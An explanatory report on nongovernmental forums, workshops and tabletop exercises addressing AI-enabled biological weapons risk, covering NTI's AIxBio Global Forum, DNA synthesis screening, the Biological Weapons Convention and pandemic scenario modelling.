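# International Forums Convened by Nongovernmental Organisations on AI-Enabled Biological Risk

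## What are these forums, and why did they begin?

Since 2023, nonprofit organisations, health-security centres and think tanks have brought together government officials, AI developers and life scientists to discuss whether artificial intelligence could help someone make a biological weapon, and what to do about it. In this report, a forum is any such meeting, or series of meetings, with a nongovernmental convenor. Some are held online over two days, some are held alongside a diplomatic conference, and some are crisis exercises. They mostly produce analyses, joint statements, and recommendations that only governments can turn into law. The recommendations cover how companies should release AI models and how DNA manufacturers should check their orders.

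The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, runs one series, the AIxBio Global Forum. "AIxBio" means the convergence of AI and the life sciences, especially AI that helps people engineer living systems.

The idea for that series came from an NTI report, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) drew on interviews with more than 30 specialists and an online workshop that August. They heard that some chatbot developers had begun working with biosecurity experts to test their models, but only ad hoc and with few chances to learn from one another. They also heard that very little information existed about what smaller developers, or developers in other parts of the world, were doing. The interviewees disagreed about the remedy. A few wanted a formal international body like the International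 Atomic Energy Agency. Others thought that AI changes too fast, and touches too many sectors, for that kind of central oversight. The interviewees also disagreed about secrecy, because a list of the most worrying biological agents would help developers block the right questions but would also help an attacker.

The report's first recommendation was a standing "AI-Bio Forum" of developers and biosecurity experts. This recommendation was the authors' own, and they did not seek a consensus among the people they had interviewed. NTI then began to set up the forum its report had recommended. It held a scoping meeting in January 2024 and convened the first session online in April, under the name International AI-Bio Forum. As might be expected of people who had accepted the invitation, the participants supported the project and noted that no global platform of the kind existed.

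### Two kinds of AI model

A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose AI model trained mainly on text. LLMs power chatbots and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). In one harmless use, a biology student asks a chatbot to explain how cells copy their DNA and then to quiz her on it. Academics told Carter and colleagues that their students already studied this way, though the academics found that the models available in 2023 gave imprecise answers to technical questions.

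A biological design tool (BDT) is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, that predicts or designs biological molecules or systems. Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. For example, a chemist who wants an enzyme that stays stable in a factory tank can use a tool such as RFdiffusion to generate candidate proteins with the structure she needs, then test the promising ones in the laboratory. The definition used here also includes AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Carter and colleagues exclude it from their narrower class of "biodesign tools" because it does not produce designs.

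Sandbrink distinguishes LLMs from BDTs because they help different people in different ways. An LLM gathers scattered knowledge and explains it to people without training, so it could let more people do what experts can already do. A BDT is of little use to a beginner, but it could let a skilled team design something that nature has not produced, which would increase the worst harm anyone could cause. If both tools are available, more people could cause this greater harm. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time and asked for careful studies of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone.

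There is also a practical reason to treat LLMs and BDTs separately. A small number of companies train the largest LLMs, and many of them keep the model on their own servers, so users never hold a copy. These companies can train the model to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious ones and cut off users. But many BDTs come from university groups that publish the whole model, because reviewers and colleagues expect to check it and build on it. Carter and colleagues point out that anyone who holds a copy can remove the safeguards. The same is true of openly released LLMs. Some BDTs can also be trained without a supercomputer.

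The number of makers matters as well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. A convenor can hope to gather the leading LLM developers in one meeting, but not the makers of a thousand biological tools. This difficulty is part of the appeal of managed access, which gives a tool or dataset only to users who meet stated conditions, with stricter checks for riskier capabilities.

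The distinction has become less clear since 2023. In a podcast from RAND (2026), a US research organisation, the biologist Steph Guerra described AI "co-scientists" that help to plan and carry out laboratory work. A spring 2026 survey of the field, summarised on NTI's page for its *AIxBio Global Forum*, found that coding agents had matured in ways that make computational biology easier to enter. If an agent can operate a BDT for a novice, a policy that assumes specialist users becomes much harder to justify. The forum's structure still partly reflects the distinction. One of its two original technical working groups deals with BDTs, and the other with horizon scanning, risk assessment and the evaluation of models.

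### From a file to a molecule

A BDT's design is at first only a file. To test it, someone has to make the molecule, and this usually starts with DNA. DNA synthesis is the chemical manufacture of DNA with a chosen sequence, without copying it from a natural organism. A laboratory sends a company the sequence as a string of letters, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research network, reports that delivery takes 24 hours in many parts of the world for short strands and about a week for gene-length pieces. The chemist with the factory tank would order a gene for her enzyme and have a harmless microbe produce the enzyme from it.

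Carter and colleagues call this step from software to physical material the digital-physical interface. It is an attractive checkpoint because the company sees both the sequence and the customer's name before shipping anything, and can check them without knowing which AI model produced the design, or whether AI was used at all. Checking the order and the customer at this point is called synthesis screening. An order calls for further checks if it contains a sequence of concern, meaning a DNA or RNA sequence that contributes to the harmfulness of a pathogen or toxin. Turning purchased DNA into a weapon would still be difficult, and Carter and colleagues list money, infrastructure and hands-on laboratory skill among the remaining barriers.

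Concern about mail-order DNA long predates concern about AI. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London flat. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), this drew considerable attention to screening DNA orders. Three years later five manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members screen both sequences and customers under a common protocol. The founders claimed to hold about 80 per cent of world gene synthesis capacity in their announcement, which Bionity published as *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009). In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance that also recommended screening both sequences and customers.

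By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. A company had to demonstrate its screening to join, but the consortium did not require a retest afterwards, and membership was voluntary. In October 2023 Carter and colleagues wrote that no country required screening. Firms that screened bore a cost their competitors could avoid, and the consortium had no power to change that.

### The treaties

States banned biological weapons long before these forums began. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its states parties may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire such weapons, or help anyone else to do so, and they must take the measures needed to prevent this at home. The convention had 189 states parties as of September 2025, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*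 (2025), a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit.

The BWC lacks a way to find out whether its members comply. It has no verification body and, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, no international organisation to implement it. The 2022 review conference approved a fourth member of staff for its secretariat, the Support Unit. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Members also exchange annual reports on matters such as their high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but the most submitted in a year, according to the Unit, is 113, well short of the full membership.

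This weakness can be overstated. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the treaty's meetings, acknowledges the missing institutions but notes that biological weapons did not spread over the past half-century as many commentators had feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. However, that record reflects restraint among states. The treaty relies on governments to monitor their own territory and sets no direct rules for companies that train AI models.

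The Security Council dealt with terrorists and other non-state actors separately. It unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, under the chapter of the UN Charter that lets it bind every member. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*, this filled a gap in international law. All states must refuse support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must adopt and enforce laws against such attempts. A committee reports to the Council on how states carry this out. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, gives the end of its mandate as November 2032. The resolution is binding, but it calls for "appropriate effective" measures and leaves much of the choice to each government, so a state could outlaw biological weapons without requiring its DNA manufacturers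 to check orders.

Repairing the BWC has been slow. The 2022 review conference set up a working group, open to all members and deciding by consensus, on seven subjects, including verification and the review of new science. The group's December 2025 session closed without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting*, 2025). After a further session in August 2026, the group had five negotiating days left, 7 to 11 December, before the next review conference in 2027. This deadlock helps explain why the forums on AI have continued, though they began well before it.

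### What a nongovernmental meeting can do

A convenor without official standing can invite people who would not otherwise meet. The April 2024 session included people from two competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, have since launched a working group on testing the biological capabilities of AI systems, which includes people from Chinese, EU, British and American bodies. Its members do not have to speak for a government or concede a negotiating position.

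Such a meeting can also try out an institution before states agree to create it. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, brought scientists from all five UN regional groups to Trieste to act as a trial scientific advisory body for the BWC, with AI as the test topic. *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) describes the exercise. The BWC had no such body then, and in August 2026 delegations were still negotiating the reporting schedule of a science and technology mechanism.

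A forum can also publish statements. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* announced a 2025 statement in which more than 35 experts called on governments, industry, scientists and funders to act. Officials can copy language from such a statement, and others can later cite it against a company.

Participants do not have to obey the forum, however. It cannot inspect a laboratory, fine a DNA manufacturer or keep an AI model off the market, and a company that agrees with its recommendations can later ignore them. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* likewise says that only states are responsible for implementing the treaty in law, while outside organisations can supply expertise, practical tools, help for small delegations and some continuity between sessions. The 2023 report was more ambitious and called for the forum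 to "establish global norms", but such norms hold only as long as developers and governments choose to follow them.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

Governments also acted during these years, though not always in the same direction. Sandbrink saw President Biden's 2023 order on AI as a first step towards a mandatory baseline for screening. A White House screening framework followed in April 2024. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, a successor to one of IGSC's founding companies, links to the framework in its compliance statement, *Sequence screening*. President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025. In Britain, ministers were considering new legislation by August 2026 to replace a purely advisory approach, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. Two months later, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced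 a lab with up to £300 million in support. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the companies' share, up to £200 million, consists of credits and model access, not cash.

Entries in the same row of the table share a date; that alone is no evidence that one led to the other.

| Date | Forums | Governments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | NTI report proposes an AI-Bio Forum | US order on AI ties federal research funding to screened DNA | Carter and colleagues; Sandbrink |
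| 11 January 2024 | Scoping meeting for the forum | – | NTI |
| 27–28 February 2024 | Trial run of a BWC science advisory body, Trieste | – | InterAcademy Partnership |
| April 2024 | First AI-Bio Forum session, online, 10–11 April | White House framework on synthesis screening | NTI; Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron |
| June 2024 | Meeting in Cambridge, UK, on a research agenda for AI safeguards | – | NTI |
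| 2024 | – | UK publishes voluntary guidance on gene synthesis | The Straits Times |
| 2025 | Statement by more than 35 experts | President Trump revokes the 2023 order | NTI; The Straits Times |
| December 2025 | – | BWC working group ends its session without a final report | CBW Events |
| Spring 2026 | AIxBio Global Forum survey of new capabilities | – | NTI |
| June 2026 | – | US order asks AI companies for voluntary access to their models | The Straits Times |
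| August 2026 | – | UK ministers consider a legal duty to screen DNA orders | The Straits Times |
| 24 October 2026 | – | UK announces its AI Biosecurity Lab | Cabinet Office |

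## Who convenes them, and what has each produced?

NTI's series began with a document, and much of its later work follows from that document's recommendations. Other convenors have held a single retreat, a pair of workshops or a day of public panels.

### NTI's 2023 report

Carter and colleagues named 27 participants in the project, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, an official from the White House science office, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer. Diggans and people at Google DeepMind also commented on the text before publication, so two companies had a chance to influence recommendations that would affect them.

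There are six recommendations:

1. Set up the AI-Bio Forum, to share good practice on guardrails (safeguards built into an AI model or placed around it) and look out for new risks.
2. Make national governance faster. Governments should try several approaches at once and give experimental bodies an end date, since some of them will fail.
3. Apply existing guardrails widely. Developers should test models before release, let users report hazardous answers, train models to refuse certain requests, and keep control of the model itself.
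4. Research the guardrails whose value is still uncertain, such as limits on access to BDTs, to computing power and to training data.
5. Strengthen checks where a digital design becomes physical material, with better screening software, legal duties for DNA manufacturers, and customer checks by other suppliers such as contract laboratories.
6. Spend much more on pandemic preparedness, including AI tools for early detection and rapid response.

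Carter and colleagues recommended further research on which BDTs developers should restrict, how developers could verify legitimate users, and how much useful work restrictions would prevent. They warned that removing pathogen genomes from the internet might be infeasible and could harm disease surveillance.

The report was bolder on national governance. It suggested that governments might explicitly empower nongovernmental bodies that develop safeguards, and it also proposed creating such a body. It then divided the work among governments, AI developers, life scientists, biosecurity organisations, funders and the proposed forum.

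### From the first meeting to the working groups

The first session, in April 2024, brought together more than 25 people to discuss the forum's scope, structure and early priorities. In January NTI had wanted the forum to share methods for testing models and to work towards global norms. After the April session NTI cited participants' feedback and also asked the forum to develop a research agenda and promote the adoption of "national and global governance mechanisms". Promoting these mechanisms requires the forum to persuade governments as well as developers. Participants also wanted countries without advanced AI to take part. One said that a country must invest to gain AI's benefits but will face the risks even if it doesn't.

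The next meeting took place in Cambridge in early June, as part of NTI's annual Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative. More than 25 experts worked on a research agenda for safeguarding LLMs, BDTs and automated science, proposed pilot projects for BDTs, and advised on how to run the forum. NTI had written a white paper on the forum's structure and the discussion paper on which the research agenda was based, so the experts were largely responding to their host's proposals.

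Two working groups met that autumn, one on 25 September and the other on 17 October, with more than 50 experts in total. Teran, writing for NTI, reports that the September group discussed metadata from biological design tools. These metadata record how someone used a tool, and a DNA manufacturer could consult them when judging an order. A project to standardise such records was already under way, and Carter and colleagues had raised a similar idea in 2023. The group also wanted research into screening proteins by structure or predicted function, as well as by similarity to known pathogens and toxins.

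The October group asked for standard ways to evaluate AI models, outside bodies able to run the tests, and a clear account of the overall risk. Both sessions mainly produced priorities for further work. NTI planned to keep the groups meeting through 2025 and scheduled the full forum's next meeting for December 2024.

### Does the forum take decisions?

The forum has more than 25 members. NTI names the 19 who wished to make their participation public. The two original working groups pass their outputs to the full forum for discussion.

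NTI's white paper *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) compares seven organisations and recommends that the forum start out like two of them: the World Economic Forum, which brings business and political leaders together, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which develops tools for biosecurity. The working groups would be temporary and would set their own initial goals. People would join because they were interested and could contribute.

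The white paper contains no voting rule or procedure for adopting a statement. The clearest evidence of how the forum reaches a public position is its July 2025 statement, which people signed as individuals. This suggests that the forum does not speak for its members as a body. Thirteen of the 19 named members signed, though some of the others may have joined later, and a missing signature need not mean disagreement. In practice, the members discuss, and then NTI or a group of signatories publishes. NTI says the structure gives the forum's recommendations "the full weight of international consideration", but this claim is hard to assess without a rule for adopting them.

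The white paper set a goal for the forum to become an entity independent of NTI, with its own staff, within two to three years, which means by July 2027 at the latest. In August 2026, NTI was still using the forum to convene its working group with Concordia AI (NTI, 2026).

The white paper considers three long-term options for the forum. A UN agency could give it standing with almost every state, but the International Civil Aviation Organization, which NTI used as its model, needs about two years to develop a standard. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with corporate members, already has a wide network but might lack influence with governments. The forum could also stay independent, though this would somewhat limit its reach. NTI thought independence was more feasible because states were unlikely to agree on a new UN body.

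### The July 2025 statement

The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) had 40 signatories in its July version and has 43 in NTI's web version. The signatories warn that AI could make biological weapons easier to obtain, help someone design pathogens worse than those found in nature, and weaken defences such as disease surveillance, medical treatments and synthesis screening. They think AI could help someone design such pathogens "within the next few years" if nobody develops sufficient guardrails, though they call the timeline uncertain.

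In a single sentence, the signatories call on national governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on governance mechanisms, technical guardrails and other approaches to safety. They give companies and scientists no separate task, and they do not ask for managed access by name or for a law on synthesis screening.

The more specific requests came from NTI. In its announcement of the statement, NTI recommended that:

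- governments and private funders invest in guardrails for biological AI tools, following a research agenda;
- public and private funders of the life sciences consider biosafety and biosecurity when they award money, and work with the Bio Funders Compact, an initiative for research funders;
- governments promote good practices, once these exist, through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives.

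NTI addressed none of these three to AI companies as such. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. They endorsed the warning and the general call, but their signatures are not evidence that they support NTI's list. The 2023 report, which needed only its five authors' agreement, was far more specific.

### The horizon scans

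A horizon scan surveys recent technical advances and those that experts expect soon. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* sets out the method. Every six months an author reviews the published literature and consults roughly 10 to 20 experts, some new and some from the previous round. The forum's working group on horizon scanning then comments on the draft and points out gaps. NTI intends the scans for legislators, biosecurity researchers and technology developers.

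The first scan, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, appeared in March 2026. It drew on interviews and other exchanges with 21 experts in late 2025. Teran identified the connection of LLMs to biological tools as perhaps the most transformative trend, and a shortage of good biological data as the main constraint.

The experts interviewed disagreed about models that work with whole genomes, such as Evo, which had produced 302 new versions of a virus that infects bacteria, 16 of them viable. Some found these models revolutionary and others found them disappointing. They also disagreed about whether further progress depends more on data or on better algorithms. The answer affects policy, because restricting access to sensitive datasets will slow a misuser more if data are the bottleneck.

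The second scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), followed that spring and described steady refinement of biological tools. In one project, an OpenAI model designed and ran 36,000 experiments through the automated laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. But experts told Teran that such laboratories still handle only particular workflows and lack a human researcher's flexibility. Several experts also complained that the field had produced many evaluations without first deciding how much risk to accept. Without that decision, governments and companies cannot use a test result to determine what to do.

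NTI announced this scan under the headline "AIxBio Horizon Scan Finds Accelerating Capabilities Require Urgent Oversight". The headline is stronger than the scan's main technical finding, which the experts described as refinement without fundamental shifts. Teran reconciles the two in her summary for NTI by arguing that small advances add up. After her interviews ended at the start of April, she also added a supplement on two general-purpose models that Anthropic and OpenAI released later that month. She called these models "step-changes". A survey done every six months will often need such additions. Teran judged that the trends in her first scan were continuing largely as expected, but only a few months had passed, and most of her forecasts were for six months to five years ahead.

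### Helena, RAND and other convenors

Helena, a US organisation that runs projects on global problems, started work on this subject in January 2023. According to its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, Helena spent six months consulting nearly 100 experts. It then gathered senior people from government, industry, think tanks and universities for two and a half days at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy. Many held government positions and spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

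Mark Dybul, a member of Helena, wrote up the results as a Chairperson's Statement, with contributions from participants. A group of experts publicly endorsed it. This format lets officials contribute without committing their governments, but readers cannot tell how many participants supported a particular recommendation.

The statement called for task forces on AI at the highest level of government, with technical working groups beneath them. It also asked governments to make DNA screening mandatory and to prepare for benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Helena's subject was wider than NTI's and included research that makes pathogens more dangerous, whether or not AI is involved, and investment in early warning of outbreaks. Helena says that the statement and related discussions influenced US executive orders on AI, but does not identify a passage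 that officials took from them.

In 2026 Helena worked with RAND on two workshops in Washington. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, held on 14–15 January. Its 22 participants included AI researchers, biotechnology leaders, biosecurity experts and ethicists. They split into small teams and devised measures to reduce the risk at different points in the chain from an AI model to a biological attack. The teams' subjects included model capabilities, weaknesses in infrastructure and supply chains, and gaps in governance. Participants identified what each proposed measure depended on, how it could fail, what trade-offs it involved and who should carry it out.

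At the second workshop, on 7 May, 15 participants with expertise in biosecurity, health, AI, national security and foreign policy had the task of turning the January ideas into implementation plans. RAND reports that they specified measures of success, the resources needed, the organisations that would have to cooperate and the likely obstacles. The plans are more detailed than anything NTI asked of its 43 signatories, and a small group can manage that detail in a day. However, no agency or company is committed to carrying out any of them.

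The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior US policymakers, meets in public. It was founded in 2014 and is now based at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. The agenda for its 4 June 2026 meeting, in the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026), lists 11 speakers on four panels, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, RAND and NTI. The panels covered how AI models could help an attacker, the attackers themselves, defences beyond DNA screening, and the computing infrastructure behind the models.

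In July, a month after the meeting, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), which made AI the sixteenth priority on the programme's list of technologies that the Commission wants the United States to develop. The Commission was adding to an existing programme and addressing a single government. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Commission wants investment in disease surveillance, diagnostics, medical countermeasures, methods for tracing an attack to its source, safeguards for AI models and better synthesis screening.

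NTI also produced an organisation, IBBIS, which it incubated to strengthen DNA screening internationally. In October 2023, Carter and colleagues expected IBBIS to launch by the end of the year. By July 2024, NTI was describing it as an independent foundation that develops tools and brings experts together in a technical consortium. NTI also noted that IBBIS might have limited reach without official ties to the UN. Its history is the closest thing to a precedent for the independence that NTI planned for the AIxBio Global Forum.

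People from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research centre, have contributed to NTI's series. Michael Montague took part in the 2023 project, and Tom Inglesby signed the 2025 statement.

The table leaves out NTI's crisis exercises in Munich, which are a separate strand of its work.

| Convenor | Date | Format | Participants | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helena | 2023 | Retreat of two and a half days, Bellagio | Senior leaders; nearly 100 experts consulted beforehand | Chairperson's Statement |
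| NTI | Report published October 2023 | Interviews and an online workshop | More than 30 interviewees | Report with six recommendations |
| NTI | 10–11 April 2024 | Online meeting | More than 25 | Aims for the forum |
| NTI | June 2024 | Meeting in Cambridge, UK | More than 25 | Research agenda and ideas for pilot projects |
| NTI | 25 September and 17 October 2024 | Two working-group sessions | More than 50 in total | Priorities for BDTs, evaluations and horizon scanning |
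| NTI | July 2025 | Statement open to further signatures | 40 signatories, later 43 | Warning and general call for action |
| NTI | March and spring 2026 | Literature review and expert interviews | 21 experts for the first scan | Two horizon scans |
| Helena and RAND | 14–15 January 2026 | Workshop in small teams, Washington | 22 | Set of mitigations with preliminary roadmaps |
| Helena and RAND | 7 May 2026 | Workshop, Washington | 15 | Implementation plans |
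| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | 4 June 2026 | Public panels, Washington | 11 panellists on the agenda | AI added to the Apollo Program |

Many of these groups broadly agreed that no single safeguard is enough. In a discussion that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) summarised in January, experts also favoured several layers of defence, including safeguards on AI models and synthesis screening. But some of this agreement comes from the same people taking part in several forums. Sarah Carter, the first author of NTI's 2023 report, and Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink, who took part in the 2023 project, all signed the 2025 statement and appeared on the Commission's agenda in 2026.

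### Did the workshops lead to RAND's August 2026 report?

In August 2026 RAND published a strategy with nine mitigations. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), they would manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attacks. Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

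The strategy depends on who the attacker is. Controls on information and materials might stop a person with little money, but a state can often get around them, so the aim with states is to make an attack look costly and unlikely to succeed. RAND therefore counts public health preparedness as a deterrent, because an attacker has less to gain from starting an outbreak if the target country can contain it quickly.

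Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* says that AI developers, DNA manufacturers and equipment suppliers may each see behaviour that looks ambiguous on its own but forms a worrying pattern when they combine their records. No single company can build a system for sharing these records, and RAND's plan would also require new research, changes to the law and international cooperation.

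According to Homeland Security News Wire, RAND's researchers developed this strategy by assessing what various attackers could do at each step towards a weapon and how each mitigation would slow them. Its account mentions neither Helena workshop, but the workshops may have fed into the strategy. Guerra was also an author of the January workshop's proceedings, and both projects tried to turn general concern into practical measures.

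RAND could also build on its own earlier work. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025) proposed seven mitigation strategies the previous September, four months before the first workshop. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, first author of the workshop proceedings, was a co-author. The journal version, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026), includes stricter enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, better disease surveillance, and checks on metadata before DNA synthesis. Controls on materials and public health measures both reappear in the August strategy, though the workshops may have refined them.

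## How do tabletop exercises work, and how did AI enter them?

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants respond to a fictional crisis that unfolds in stages, called moves. The organisers write the story beforehand. At each move they give the group a new date, updated counts of the sick and dead, and often a film in the style of a news report. A facilitator then leads a discussion of what governments, companies or international bodies should do, and the story jumps forward by weeks or months. Afterwards the organisers write a report.

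According to NTI, the main reasons for holding such exercises are to help experts find gaps in the world's defences and to draw senior leaders' attention to biological risk. The second aim probably affects the design. In all of NTI's exercises the outbreak spreads around the world. If the police arrested the attackers in the first week, senior officials would have little to discuss.

### NTI's exercises before AI

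NTI ran its first exercise in Munich on 14 February 2019, the day before that year's Munich Security Conference (MSC), a large annual meeting on international security. It ran three more, one a year through 2022, and held the last two online.

Biotechnology was part of these scenarios from the start, but at first only as the cause of the outbreak. In NTI's *Tabletop Exercise for Senior Global Leaders on International Response* (2019), terrorists release a genetically engineered strain of plague. Participants mostly discussed how international bodies would coordinate their response.

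A year later, one of the exercise's two goals was to highlight the risks that come with rapid technical advances, according to *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Cameron, Yassif and colleagues, 2020). Several participants from private companies were surprised to learn how little international oversight DNA synthesis had. NTI then recommended a new international body to identify and reduce risks from biotechnology. *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac) repeated the recommendation after the 2021 exercise. IBBIS, which NTI later incubated, does part of that job.

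The 2022 story added hacking. A state attacks a rival's cattle, the virus spreads to people, and the attacker's hackers disrupt the response to hide who was responsible. NTI recommended that governments, industry and scientists identify the most serious cybersecurity weaknesses in biology and fix them. The technology in NTI's recommendations tended to match the technology in the story, which NTI also wrote.

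| Year | Fictional cause | Toll in the story | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Terrorists release an engineered plague strain | Nearly 80% of those infected had died by the second stage | NTI |
| 2020 | Accident at a secret state weapons laboratory | More than 2 billion cases, more than 50 million deaths | Cameron and colleagues |
| 2021 | Terrorist attack with a virus from a poorly supervised laboratory | More than 3 billion cases, 270 million deaths | Yassif and colleagues |
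| 2022 | State attack on cattle that spreads to people | 2.2 billion cases, 120 million deaths | NTI |

### The 2024 exercise on "smart" pandemics

AI first featured in the Munich exercises in February 2024, a year before NTI used it. FP Analytics, the research division of Foreign Policy magazine, ran an exercise alongside the conference with the MSC and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which supports vaccine development. It followed a round table on AI and biosecurity that FP Analytics and CEPI had held during the UN General Assembly the previous September.

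FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024) describes the exercise, in which 24 participants worked in small teams, each playing a government or an organisation, such as China, the World Health Organization (WHO) or an invented coalition for the responsible use of AI. In the scenario's first move, a new respiratory disease kills a fifth of the people who catch it. An invented consortium uses AI to design a vaccine, while social media campaigns claim that nobody should trust AI technologies. Seven months later, the vaccine is working and a terrorist group announces that it made the virus with recruited scientists, stolen equipment and AI tools.

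After this announcement, the teams moved from discussing vaccine supplies and protective equipment to discussing weapons. The team playing the UN's disarmament office started an investigation but warned that it would be hard to establish who was responsible. The AI coalition's team argued that the industry should regulate itself because it understood the possible misuses best, and that punitive rules could hold back life-saving work. The team playing Africa's public health agency pointed out that its region had neither produced the virus it was suffering from nor developed the technology used to make it.

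After the second move, the participants gave their own views and described the screening of DNA orders as urgent. FP Analytics added, from its own research, that chatbots at the time offered an attacker only limited help and that BDTs were the more serious long-term risk.

### NTI's February 2025 exercise

NTI and the MSC held their fifth joint exercise in February 2025, after a gap of three years. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) reports on the exercise. The 14 participants had experience in AI, biotechnology, security and public health, and they spoke as themselves for most of the exercise.

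The scenario begins on 15 July 2026 in Ankovia, an invented country. Doctors in several cities find cases of an unusual viral disease at the same time, which suggests that someone released the virus deliberately. Scientists see signs of genetic engineering. The disease has already reached 12 other countries, no vaccine or treatment works, and some countries are running short of ventilators. Participants discussed what BDTs are, how someone might have misused them and why so few guardrails exist.

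By 12 August the WHO has declared a pandemic emergency. Investigators identify the attackers as KILL-9, an Ankovian extremist group with money and trained microbiologists. Its members want to bring down society and expect to survive on a well-stocked rural compound. They obtained equipment and synthetic DNA by posing as a biotechnology start-up, and evidence from the compound confirms that they used BDTs. Meanwhile, others are using AI to speed up vaccine development. Participants then discussed what AI adds to the abilities of terrorists and states.

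The last move was set a year later, on 14 August 2027, as vaccine distribution began. Participants now acted as members of an international commission of inquiry. They judged six policy options by their effectiveness, their feasibility and how much useful science they might prevent, and rated managed access to BDTs as the most promising.

| Date in the story | Cases | Deaths | Deaths per recorded case |
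|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | 1.5% |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | 2.7% |
| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | 7.0% |

Severance and colleagues describe no point at which a participant's decision changed the course of the outbreak.

### Where the 60 million deaths come from

Two specialists at Deloitte, a consulting firm, built the model behind these numbers. For each of the WHO's six regions, it divides the population into groups, such as people who could catch the disease, people who are infectious and people who have recovered, and moves people between them at fixed rates.

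The speed of the outbreak depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects when nobody is immune. The modellers set it at 2.4, based on outbreaks of a natural relative of the virus in Canada and the United States in 2022. On day 30, masks and social distancing cut it by 40 per cent:

2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44

After ten rounds of transmission, a single case leads to about 6,300 new ones at 2.4 and about 38 at 1.44. The outbreak keeps growing even at 1.44, because that is still more than 1. In the story's totals, cases double about every 10 days between July and August 2026, and about every 33 days on average over the following year.

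The number of deaths depends mainly on hospitals. One infected person in ten becomes so ill that they need a ventilator. The modellers assumed that 90 per cent of these patients seek treatment, that 95 per cent of those who get a ventilator survive, and that everyone who needs one and does not get one dies. If there were enough ventilators for everyone who sought treatment, the share of infected people who eventually died would be:

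10% × (10% + 90% × 5%) = 1.45%

With no ventilators, it would be 10 per cent. The outcome must fall between these two values, depending on how many patients get one.

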